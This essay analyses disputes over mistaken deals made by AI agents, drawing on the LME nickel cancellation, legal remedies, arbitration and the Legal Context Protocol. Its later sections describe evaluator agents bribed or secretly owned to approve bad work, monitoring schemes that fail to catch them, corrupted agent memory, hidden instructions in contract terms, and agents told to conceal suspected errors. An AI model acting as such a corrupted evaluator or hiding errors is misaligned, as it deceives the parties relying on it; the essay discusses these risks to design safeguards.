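A sister company, LME Clear, guarantees every trade on the exchange. It protects itself by collecting margin, a deposit that grows with a trader's losses. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, traders feared a nickel shortage and the price began to rise. Firms that were short had to pay more margin, and some bought nickel to avoid paying even more, which pushed the price up further.

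| London time | Price per tonne | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 4, close | $28,919 | – |
| March 7, close | $48,078 | – |
| March 8, 4:49 a.m. | About $60,000 | LME staff switch off the price bands |
| March 8, 6:08 a.m. | $101,365 | Price peaks |
| March 8, 8:15 a.m. | Above $80,000 | LME suspends nickel trading |
| March 8, 12:05 p.m. | – | LME cancels every nickel trade since midnight |

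At $80,000 a tonne, a firm that was short one tonne of nickel would have owed about $32,000 more than at the previous day's close. Across all members, the extra margin came to $19.75 billion, due by 9:00 that morning. According to Heilbron's *Lessons From Trade Cancellation at the LME in March 2022* (2025), 12 of LME Clear's 45 members would have defaulted, and their losses would have exceeded the fund meant to cover them by about $400 million. LME Clear would then have had to buy nickel to close the defaulters' positions, which would have raised the price and caused more defaults, a process its chief executive, Adrian Farnham, called a "death spiral".

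The Court of Appeal's *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024) describes a 52-minute meeting at which executives considered alternatives to cancelling the trades. Everyone who spoke opposed letting the trades stand and collecting margin at the traded prices. They also rejected changing the prices, because the traders might never have agreed to the new ones.

The remaining alternative was to let the trades stand but calculate margin from the previous day's price. Members would then have owed only $570 million more according to the Court of Appeal, or $750 million according to the High Court's *Elliott Associates L.P. and other v The London Metal Exchange* (2023). Farnham refused because LME Clear might have held too little collateral, and he thought some members could default even on the smaller margin calls. That left the LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, with little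 choice but to cancel. Nobody at the meeting could say when trading had become disorderly, so he cancelled the trades made from midnight onward.

### Who gained and who lost

Heilbron estimates that the cancellation wiped out $1.3 billion of profits and matching losses. Firms that had bought at the highest prices escaped those purchases, and firms that were short escaped the margin demands. The firms that had sold at those prices lost their profits. The hedge fund Elliott put its loss at $456 million, and the trading firm Jane Street at $15 million.

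Both sued the LME. Jane Street's lawyer called the cancellation a "multi-billion-dollar bailout" of Tsingshan, according to Business Recorder's *London court told*. Chamberlain denied acting for any particular firm. The claimants also complained that the LME had heard from members who feared default but not from the traders who would lose money from a cancellation.

The High Court ruled for the LME in November 2023, accepting that the exchange had acted in the interest of the whole market and had too little time to consult. British law protects an exchange from damages for its regulatory decisions unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights, so Elliott also argued that the LME had unlawfully taken its property. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2024 that the trades were property, but subject to the LME's power to cancel them, as Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts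 collide* explains. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal on January 29, 2025, and three other groups of claimants then dropped their cases, according to LME's *Judicial review*.

These rulings establish that the cancellation was lawful, but not that it was the best choice, because the judges deferred to the exchange's expertise and asked only whether a reasonable exchange could have acted as it did.

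The regulator's later findings made the LME look worse. Price bands should have slowed the rise, but the overnight team in Hong Kong, usually two people, switched them off at 4:49. Nobody had trained them to treat extreme prices as a sign of disorder, and they thought their job was to let genuine trades through. They emailed price alerts to inboxes that nobody checked at night. The price then rose by more than $41,000 in 79 minutes, which the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) concludes was faster than the bands would have allowed if they had worked as designed. Chamberlain cancelled the trades without knowing that the bands were off.

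The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, fined the LME £9.2 million for these failings, but the fine didn't compensate the traders. NYSE, by contrast, paid members who lost money after its failed opening in 2023. The LME now requires weekly reports of large positions held outside the exchange and has announced better daily price limits and closer monitoring. The FCA has also issued its own rules on outside positions.

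Some traders left the LME. The Dutch fund manager Transtrend closed all its positions there because it had "lost confidence", according to FIA's *Nickel futures bouncing back*. Large US banks also lowered their credit ratings for LME Clear. Heilbron is more worried about incentives. A clearing house puts some of its own money at risk so that it has a reason to watch its members. It has less reason to do so if the exchange can cancel the trades that would make it lose that money. A marketplace for agents would have the same conflict if it guaranteed deals and could also cancel them.

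### When the goods have moved on

A trader who bought nickel at $60,000 and sold it at $90,000 that morning lost the profit, but at least the LME cancelled both trades. It could not cancel deals made earlier or elsewhere. Months before, Elliott had bought the right to purchase nickel cheaply, so it kept that right but lost its sales at high prices. A firm that had bought nickel on another exchange to cover a sale on the LME could have been left with metal it didn't want.

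The sensor sale has the same problem, which gets worse as the chain of sales gets longer. Suppose the third firm sells its 400 sensors to a machine builder for $44 each, and the builder spends $2,500 fitting 100 of them. The table compares each firm's position with its position before the deals, counting each sensor as worth $48 and assuming the builder can remove the fitted ones undamaged.

| Remedy | Manufacturer | Buyer | Third firm | Machine builder | All four |
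| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel every sale | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$2,500 | −$2,500 |
| Cancel the first sale, buyer pays $48 for each resold sensor | 0 | −$3,200 | +$1,600 | +$1,600 | 0 |
| Cancel the first sale, buyer hands over its $16,000 | −$3,200 | 0 | +$1,600 | +$1,600 | 0 |
| Move the first price to $43.20 | −$4,800 | +$1,600 | +$1,600 | +$1,600 | 0 |

Cancelling every sale is the only remedy here that leaves the four firms poorer as a group. The others just move money between the firms, while cancellation also wastes the builder's work. The waste grows as people use the goods, so cancelling a whole chain makes the most sense within minutes, before anyone has shipped or installed anything.

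Paying in money avoids the waste, but somebody has to choose the amount. It seems fair for an innocent buyer to pay only the $16,000 it received, and for a buyer that recognised the error to pay the full $19,200. A dishonest buyer that resold the sensors at $52 each would receive $20,800, so it could pay $19,200 and still make a profit. A court could instead order disgorgement, which means handing over the whole gain. In *Big Mistake(s)*, Becher and Zarsky (2025) reconsider both kinds of remedy for consumers' digital contracts, where there may be no physical goods to return.

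The amount the buyer owes also depends on the valuation date. If the price of a sensor rises to $55 before a court decides, and the court uses that price, the buyer would owe $22,000 for 400 sensors, which is $6,000 more than it received. Using the price on the day of the resale avoids this and gives neither side a reason to delay. No choice of date helps if the buyer has spent the money and can't pay.

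A price adjustment disrupts the least but, as the LME objected, it holds the buyer to a price that it never accepted.

### Protection for a later buyer

The law often protects a third firm that bought the goods from the original buyer, even if the original sale is later cancelled. Normally nobody can pass on better ownership than they have, so a person who buys stolen goods has to return them. A voidable contract is an exception, because until the seller sets it aside, the buyer can pass ownership to someone who pays for the goods in good faith and without notice of the problem. Britain's Sale of Goods Act and the American Uniform Commercial Code both contain versions of this rule.

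The third firm would probably qualify, because it paid $16,000 and a 17% discount is a weak sign of trouble. If the price had been $6 a sensor, it would have had reason to ask questions. Its position is less secure if the sensors never left the manufacturer's warehouse, because it may then have only the buyer's promise to deliver them.

Whether a later buyer keeps the goods can depend on whether the seller cancelled the first sale before or after that buyer's purchase. In an English case from the 1960s, a man sold his Jaguar to a fraudster whose cheque bounced. He couldn't find the fraudster, so he told the police and a motoring organisation at once. The court held that this was enough to undo the sale, and a finance company that later bought the car in good faith lost it. By the same reasoning, a third firm that bought the sensors at 60 seconds could lose them if the manufacturer's software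 had detected the error and rejected the sale at 30 seconds, but could keep them if the software took 90. The third firm would have no way of knowing which had happened, so a rule that depends on timing makes little sense between agents. A marketplace could solve this with a public record of disputed goods that every agent checks before it buys.

Protecting the later buyer also creates an opportunity for abuse. A buyer that spots a mistake could sell the goods to a related company and claim that an innocent party now owns them. Courts can reject a sham sale, but a seller may find it hard to prove that two agents belong to the same people.

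### The free option

Traders normally pay for an option, which lets them decide later whether to go through with a trade. A generous right to undo mistakes can give a firm the same choice for free.

Suppose a buyer orders 1,000 sensors at $48 and can withdraw within ten days by saying that its agent made a mistake. By then the market price is equally likely to be $55 or $41. If the order binds the buyer, it gains $7,000 or loses $7,000, so its average gain is zero. If it can withdraw, it keeps the sensors at $55 and cancels at $41:

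½ × $7,000 + ½ × $0 = $3,500

The manufacturer loses $3,500 on average, and charging more doesn't prevent the loss. At $52 a sensor, the buyer still keeps the order if the market price rises to $55 and cancels if it falls to $41. The manufacturer ends up with either $52 or a sensor worth $41, an average of $46.50, which is less than the $48 it started with. It breaks even only by charging $55, and at that price the buyer has no reason to order. An advance payment of $3,500 would cover the loss, but the buyer would then be paying for an ordinary option.

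The buyer in this example lies about the mistake, but an honest firm can benefit too. If its agent really did order 1,000 sensors when the firm wanted 200, the firm can wait, keep the extra 800 if the price rises, and report the mistake only if the price falls. That choice is worth $2,800 on average. Checking whether the mistake is genuine doesn't solve this problem, because the firm's report would be true. The draft European model terms that let a firm accept or reject an unexpected result come close to granting this option explicitly.

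EU consumer law already addresses this danger. Shoppers can generally return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but not if its price depends on movements in financial markets that the seller can't control. Sales of computing time and metals through agents could need a similar exception.

### Disowning an agent's losing deals

Riedl and Desai argue more broadly that if a principal could keep its agent's good deals and reject its bad ones, nobody could rely on a contract made through an agent. They expect that other firms would stop dealing with agents and that commerce through agents would almost vanish. They also describe how a dishonest principal could hide behind an agent, make risky deals, and back out of those that went badly. Restaurants already have a mild form of this problem with bots that book tables to resell. If a bot finds no customer, the restaurant has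 an empty table and may not know whom to charge.

A human agent who conceals that they are acting for a principal is personally bound by the contract, and one who exceeds their authority can owe damages to the other side. These rules offer less protection when the agent is software, because a program can't pay. Riedl and Desai therefore want agents to disclose whom they represent, so that the other side can decide whether to trust that person and knows whom to pursue.

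This is a convincing argument against letting principals withdraw whenever they like. It doesn't rule out a remedy for errors that the other side could see, since nobody needs to rely on a $4.80 price that they recognise as a slip. Riedl and Desai also accept a right to withdraw in one setting, pointing out that a bank can often reverse a card payment if the principal believes that the agent exceeded its authority. In practice such claims are weaker than this suggests, and a dishonest customer would claim to believe the same thing.

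There seem to be no reliable public figures on how many card disputes involve false claims. A merchant loses a dispute when its evidence falls short, which can happen whether the customer lied, forgot the purchase or didn't recognise the shop's name on the statement. Many of the available estimates come from companies that sell protection against disputes. Agents could make false claims easier to make, because "my agent misunderstood me" is often true and is hard to disprove without a record of the instruction.

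### What safeguards cost honest claimants

Short deadlines reduce the value of waiting. If the sensor price can move only 50 cents either way within NYSE's 30-minute deadline, the right to withdraw is worth $250 on average instead of $3,500. But an honest firm whose staff are asleep would also miss a deadline that short, and a small shop is less able than a large manufacturer to rely on software for monitoring.

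Prompt notice, which the European model terms require in several versions, is more forgiving because the time starts when the firm finds the error or should have found it. It forces the firm to decide whether to cancel before it knows much about where the price is going, but an honest firm also has to decide early, perhaps before it understands what its agent did. Some firms would respond by sending a notice about every doubtful deal, so a notice should commit the sender to cancelling if its claim succeeds.

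A fee for failed claims discourages only the weakest ones. The NYSE charges $500 for a failed appeal. If a marketplace charged the same for any failed claim, a buyer who could escape a $7,000 loss by lying would gain on average if the lie had more than about a 7% chance of success. The same fee could stop an honest firm with a $1,000 loss and a 30% chance of proving it, because the firm would expect to recover $300 and pay $350 in fees. A fee proportional to the claim treats small claimants better, but to deter every lie with less than a 50% chance of success, it has to equal the full amount at stake. Few honest firms would risk that much unless their evidence was excellent.

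Making the claimant pay the other side's costs is the most precise safeguard. EU shoppers who change their minds may have to pay for return postage and for any value the goods lost through excessive use. Banks promise to cover losses when they ask for a wire transfer back. In the sensor chain, a manufacturer that wanted every sale cancelled would owe the machine builder $2,500 for its wasted work.

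The marketplace could also make the claimant pay for any change in the market price since the deal. This removes the free option, because a buyer that withdraws after a fall from $48 to $41 owes the $7,000 it was trying to avoid. The manufacturer with the $4.80 error would still benefit from cancelling. If the price had risen to $55, it would pay the buyer $7,000 and still save a net $43,200. But the buyer whose agent ordered 800 sensors too many would gain very little. After a fall to $41, it would pay $5,600 to return them, as much as it would lose by reselling them.

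The LME also limited such claims before they arose. Under its rules at the time, members could not cancel an error trade whose price was within a set distance of the market, so these trades stood whether or not the claim of error was honest. A trader whose order fell outside the price bands had to contact the exchange and confirm that the price was intentional, which would make a later claim of mistake hard to believe. A marketplace could require the same confirmation from agents. This would hurt an honest firm whose agent confirms a price without noticing its own misreading, as could happen with the software firm's $6,000 offer.

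## Who decides, how fast and on what record

A fee for failed claims works only if a person or program decides which claims fail. That decision requires evidence, and in a deal between agents most of the evidence is stored on the two firms' own computers.

How much evidence a ruling needs depends on the question. An exchange official can rule by comparing two prices, while a judge deciding whether the buyer recognised an error needs the buyer's records and time to read them.

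### Five kinds of decision-maker

In arbitration, two sides agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) give a price and a timetable for one such service. An evaluator agent is a program that checks delivered work and either releases the money in escrow or returns it. The table compares the arbitration service and the evaluator agent with the decision-makers in earlier cases.

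| Decision-maker | Speed | Cost | Independence | Power to enforce | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Almost three years in both *Quoine* and the LME nickel case | Mostly lawyers' fees | Strong | Can order payment, though less easily abroad | Yes |
| Arbitrator with AI help | About nine weeks, plus a comment stage | $2,500 per claim | Strong | Courts can enforce the award | Very limited |
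| Marketplace official | Usually 30 minutes at NYSE | $500 for a failed appeal | Weak if the marketplace caused the error | Direct, but only over members | Yes, generally the same day |
| Token holders or validators | 7 days for Cetus, about 49 expected for Arbitrum | No standard fee | Voters may have a stake | Direct, but only on their own network | No regular route |
| Evaluator agent | As fast as it can check the work | Usually a share of the job's fee | Depends on who runs it | Only over money in escrow | None in the basic design |

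An evaluator agent is the only decision-maker that might have ruled before the buyer resold the 400 sensors. A slower one can still be useful if somebody freezes the goods and money first. Arbitrum's council, for example, froze funds within hours so that they could be held for a vote that takes weeks.

The marketplace official offers the best mix of speed and opportunity to appeal, but has a conflict of interest when judging the marketplace's own failures. Quoine cancelled trades that its neglected software had helped cause, and lost in court. Token holders have a different conflict of interest, because a ruling can affect the value of their tokens.

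Enforcement matters most when the firms are in different countries. *Appendix E* of the Legal Context Protocol, a standard for recording agents' deals, notes that arbitration awards are generally easier to enforce abroad than court judgments because of a treaty, the New York Convention.

### Arbitration for agent disputes

In April 2026 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which has handled disputes for a century, set out its position in *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* The piece summarises a paper by the AAA's president, Bridget McCormack, and the law professor David Hoffman. They doubt that the market will build the legal infrastructure agents need. If nobody builds it, they expect courts and regulators to apply doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. They want the companies building agent commerce and the institutions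 supporting it to design that infrastructure deliberately.

The AAA would gain business from such a system, and it has described the law less pessimistically elsewhere. In June it noted that contract law has long accommodated automated contracting, citing the American statute and the UN model law. The two views are compatible, because both texts recognise contracts between programs but leave much about mistakes unsettled.

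According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), McCormack and Hoffman are also concerned that one error could be repeated across thousands or millions of deals. They think this could lead to class actions, in which many people with the same complaint sue together. A class action would suit a case such as a million nine-cent overcharges. Hoffman also observes that courts have always adapted to new technology case by case. It is unclear whether that will be enough this time.

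The American Arbitration Association already accepts disputes over agents' transactions, including disputes about authorisation and responsibility, according to its *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes*. It also offers an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party commercial disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The software summarises each side's case, lets both sides comment on the summaries, and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the final award.

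The process takes the nine weeks shown in the table if both sides use all their time. The respondent has ten business days to answer, three rounds of submissions take ten business days each, and the award is due five business days after the comment stage. Either side can ask for five extra business days in each round.

A $2,500 filing fee would be about 6% of the manufacturer's $43,200 loss, and the award can shift that fee to the loser. But the buyer that overpaid the persistent seller by $1,050 would pay more than twice its loss just to file.

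The other side must also agree to use the service. If the contract provides for AAA arbitration and the respondent refuses, the case goes into the ordinary AAA process. If the agents met through an open protocol and didn't agree on how to resolve disputes, a buyer with $40,000 to lose has little reason to consent. The AAA can also remove a case with more than two parties, so the manufacturer would probably need another forum for a ruling that binds both the buyer and the third firm.

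*The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the service had issued no award by March, when it handled only construction disputes. A losing party might challenge an award in court. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* lists unfair procedure, algorithmic bias and improper delegation as possible grounds. Improper delegation would apply if the human arbitrator had effectively left the decision to the software. Within the AAA's process, the arbitrator can correct only clerical, typing and calculation errors after the award.

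### When another agent releases the money

Evaluator agents could be cheap enough to decide disputes that no arbitrator would take. The Agent Commerce Protocol already relies on them to approve work before its escrow contract pays. ERC-8183, a standard proposed for Ethereum in March 2026, has a similar design. A job moves from open to funded to submitted to finished, with no separate appeal stage, though developers can attach their own rules.

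Both the buyer and the seller have to trust the evaluator, and Mao and colleagues describe several ways that trust could fail. A seller might secretly pay the evaluator to approve bad work. One person might run many evaluators under different names, so the system is likely to pick one of them. The seller might secretly own the evaluator, or somebody might rig the selection in favor of a dishonest one. A corrupt evaluator can also harm the seller by rejecting good work.

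This threat is mostly a forecast. Mao and colleagues class it among the more speculative in their survey, and the only direct support they list is two documents about the protocols themselves. But the incentive is clear when one program can release $48,000.

They propose four kinds of oversight:

- **Bonds:** an evaluator deposits money and loses it for misconduct.
- **Committees:** several evaluators decide together, chosen at random and in large enough numbers to outvote a few dishonest ones.
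- **Secured hardware:** special chips provide evidence that the evaluators are independent.
- **Monitoring:** software flags evaluators with unusual approval rates.

A $5,000 bond is a poor deterrent if a seller can offer the evaluator a share of $48,000. Hardware can show which program ran, but not who paid its owner. Monitoring is difficult because a bribed evaluator and an honest one that works with good sellers will both approve nearly everything.

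A random committee probably resists bribery best of the four, but Mao and colleagues warn that checks by several language models fail together if the models share a flaw. Vaughn (2026), in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce*, describes an "Internet Court" in which 1,001 AI validators decide a case for less than $1.50. She gives no source for these figures. Even if they are right, the validators' opinions would not be independent if they were all copies of one model.

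*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes using separate agents to set the rules for a task, carry it out and judge the result. This prevents an agent from judging its own work, but separate agents can still have the same owner. A marketplace should therefore check who owns each evaluator, and let a person hear appeals involving large sums.

### What the record has to contain

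The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists four questions that a dispute over an agent's deal raises: who is behind an action, whom they act for, what the parties agreed, and where the agent's authority ends. A claim of mistake also raises the question of what each side knew and when.

In the sensor sale, the manufacturer's instruction would show whether an employee typed $4.80 or the agent wrote it. The messages would show whether the buyer's agent invented a discount. The accepted terms would show whether the manufacturer was selling sensors or protective caps, and whether the two sides had agreed on a deadline for complaints. With the exact version and settings of each agent, an expert could rerun the conversation to test the effect of a false statement.

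The time of each step can decide the case by itself. Under the majority's test in *Quoine*, nothing learned after the contract counts, so two firms' logs could support opposite rulings if their clocks differ by a minute.

A perfect record can prove that an agent took an action without proving that the action satisfied its principal's instruction. IETF's *ADRP* (2026), a draft procedure for disputes between agents, separates these two kinds of proof. Code can settle whether the agent sent an order for 1,000 sensors. To settle whether 1,000 was the right number, the draft requires acceptance criteria that the parties wrote in advance in machine-readable form. If the criteria are missing or too vague, the dispute goes to an arbitrator.

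### The Legal Context Protocol

The most prominent attempt to create a shared record is the Legal Context Protocol (LCP). The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, launched it on June 24, 2026, with contributors including Google, IBM and Circle. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* presents it as a free standard for finding the terms of a deal beforehand and proving them afterwards.

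A seller places a small file at a fixed address on its website. In the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, from a draft published before the launch, the only required entry is a link to the seller's legal terms. Sellers can add more in four levels:

- **Level 1:** the buyer's agent can find the terms, and accepts them by going ahead with the deal.
- **Level 2:** the seller publishes a fingerprint of the terms, a code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file.
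- **Level 3:** the buyer's agent signs the fingerprint, the details of the deal and the time.
- **Level 4:** the seller names a way to resolve disputes, the governing law, and contacts for returns and complaints.

Level 1 is weak evidence of the terms, because the seller can change the document later. No binding court decision has established that a principal accepts such terms when its agent buys something. From level 2 up, each side can keep a copy of the terms and check it against the fingerprint recorded with the payment.

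The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* gives an example in which an agent is about to commit its firm to spending $25,000 a year on a data service. The firm's policy requires a person to approve anything above $10,000, so the software stops before signing. The agent signs only after an employee reads the terms and approves.

The Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* recommends asking for approval in these cases:

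- the amount exceeds a limit that the buyer has set
- the terms use the law of a place the agent hasn't dealt with before
- the terms name an unfamiliar body to resolve disputes
- the agent has never dealt with this seller
- the agent finds something else unusual about the deal

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) offers advice on which purchases should wait for approval, but each buyer sets its own policy, and a supervising agent can give the approval instead of a person. The AAA itself describes LCP as an audit trail and "not a checkpoint in the transaction". PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) therefore overstates what the standard does when it reports that LCP halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off.

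The policy check uses structured data, such as the amount and the governing law, and ignores the wording of the terms. This protects it from instructions hidden in the text, but the check would miss an unfair clause that appears only there.

LCP could even make things worse for the manufacturer. At level 3, the buyer would have signed proof of a deal at $4.80, and nothing in the shared record would show that the manufacturer meant $48. LCP would be more useful in a dispute over what the seller promised about returns. It would also give the two firms a forum if the terms named one. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to negotiate one after the loss.

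Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, doubts that LCP will spread quickly. Sellers don't have to adopt it, and it helps only in a dispute, which is rare. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which run major protocols for agent commerce, were not founding contributors and could build their own versions. But adopting LCP takes almost no effort, because a seller only has to add one file. Four Pillars thinks a successful test in a real dispute would help adoption most.

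### Who holds the evidence

LCP covers only part of the record that a ruling on a mistake would need.

| Record | Who usually holds it | Can the other side see it? | In LCP's list of evidence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal's instruction | Principal and the agent's operator | Usually not | Only the buyer's policy, which is normally private |
| Messages between the agents | Both sides | Yes, in its own copy | No |
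| Terms accepted | Both sides | Yes | Yes, with a fingerprint from level 2 |
| Agent's version and settings | Operator or model supplier | Usually not | No |
| Time of each step | Each side's own systems | Only for shared steps | Time of acceptance, from level 3 |
| Agent's working notes | Operator | Usually not | No |

Each side often needs the other's private records. To prove that the buyer's agent recognised the $4.80 as an error, the manufacturer would want the buyer's notes. A court can order the buyer to produce them, but under the AAA's AI-led rules the arbitrator considers only what the parties choose to submit, and the timetable has no step for demanding documents. The service is therefore a reasonable choice for a dispute over delivery, but a poor one for a claim that depends on what the buyer knew.

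Operators also have a conflict of interest. If an agent ignored its user's instruction, the company that runs the agent may be liable and may hold the only copy of that instruction. IETF's *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026) proposes that the user alone sign the record of what the agent may do, so that nobody has to rely on the operator's word. This working draft has not been adopted as a standard and was due to expire on November 22.

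A firm could protect its secrets and still make later tampering detectable by giving the marketplace a fingerprint of its full log when the deal closes. The marketplace couldn't read the log from the fingerprint, but if the firm produced the log in a dispute, the marketplace could check that nobody had changed it. The check wouldn't reveal anything the firm had left out of the log from the start. A marketplace could also rule against a firm that failed to keep the records it had agreed to, which would give both sides a reason not to lose them.

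### An agent's account of its reasons

If someone asks the buyer's agent the next morning why it bought 1,000 sensors, it will probably give a sensible answer, such as low stock and a good price. But the model writes that answer after the event, and it may not describe what produced the order. Mao and colleagues note that the path from a language model's input to its action is opaque, and that one decision may draw on thousands of pieces of data. Someone may also have corrupted the agent's stored memory, in which case even a faithful summary of it would be wrong.

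Notes the agent wrote before the purchase are better evidence, because there was not yet a dispute to win. They are still incomplete, and the firm that benefits from them controls the agent. A firm could instruct its agent never to mention a suspected error, and its records would then show no sign that the agent had suspected one.

If a note hurts the firm that kept it, it deserves more weight, because the firm is unlikely to have invented it. A judge or arbitrator should still compare the note with the price, the messages and what the agent did next. An agent that suspected an error and asked the manufacturer to confirm the price acted very differently from one that immediately ordered the maximum.
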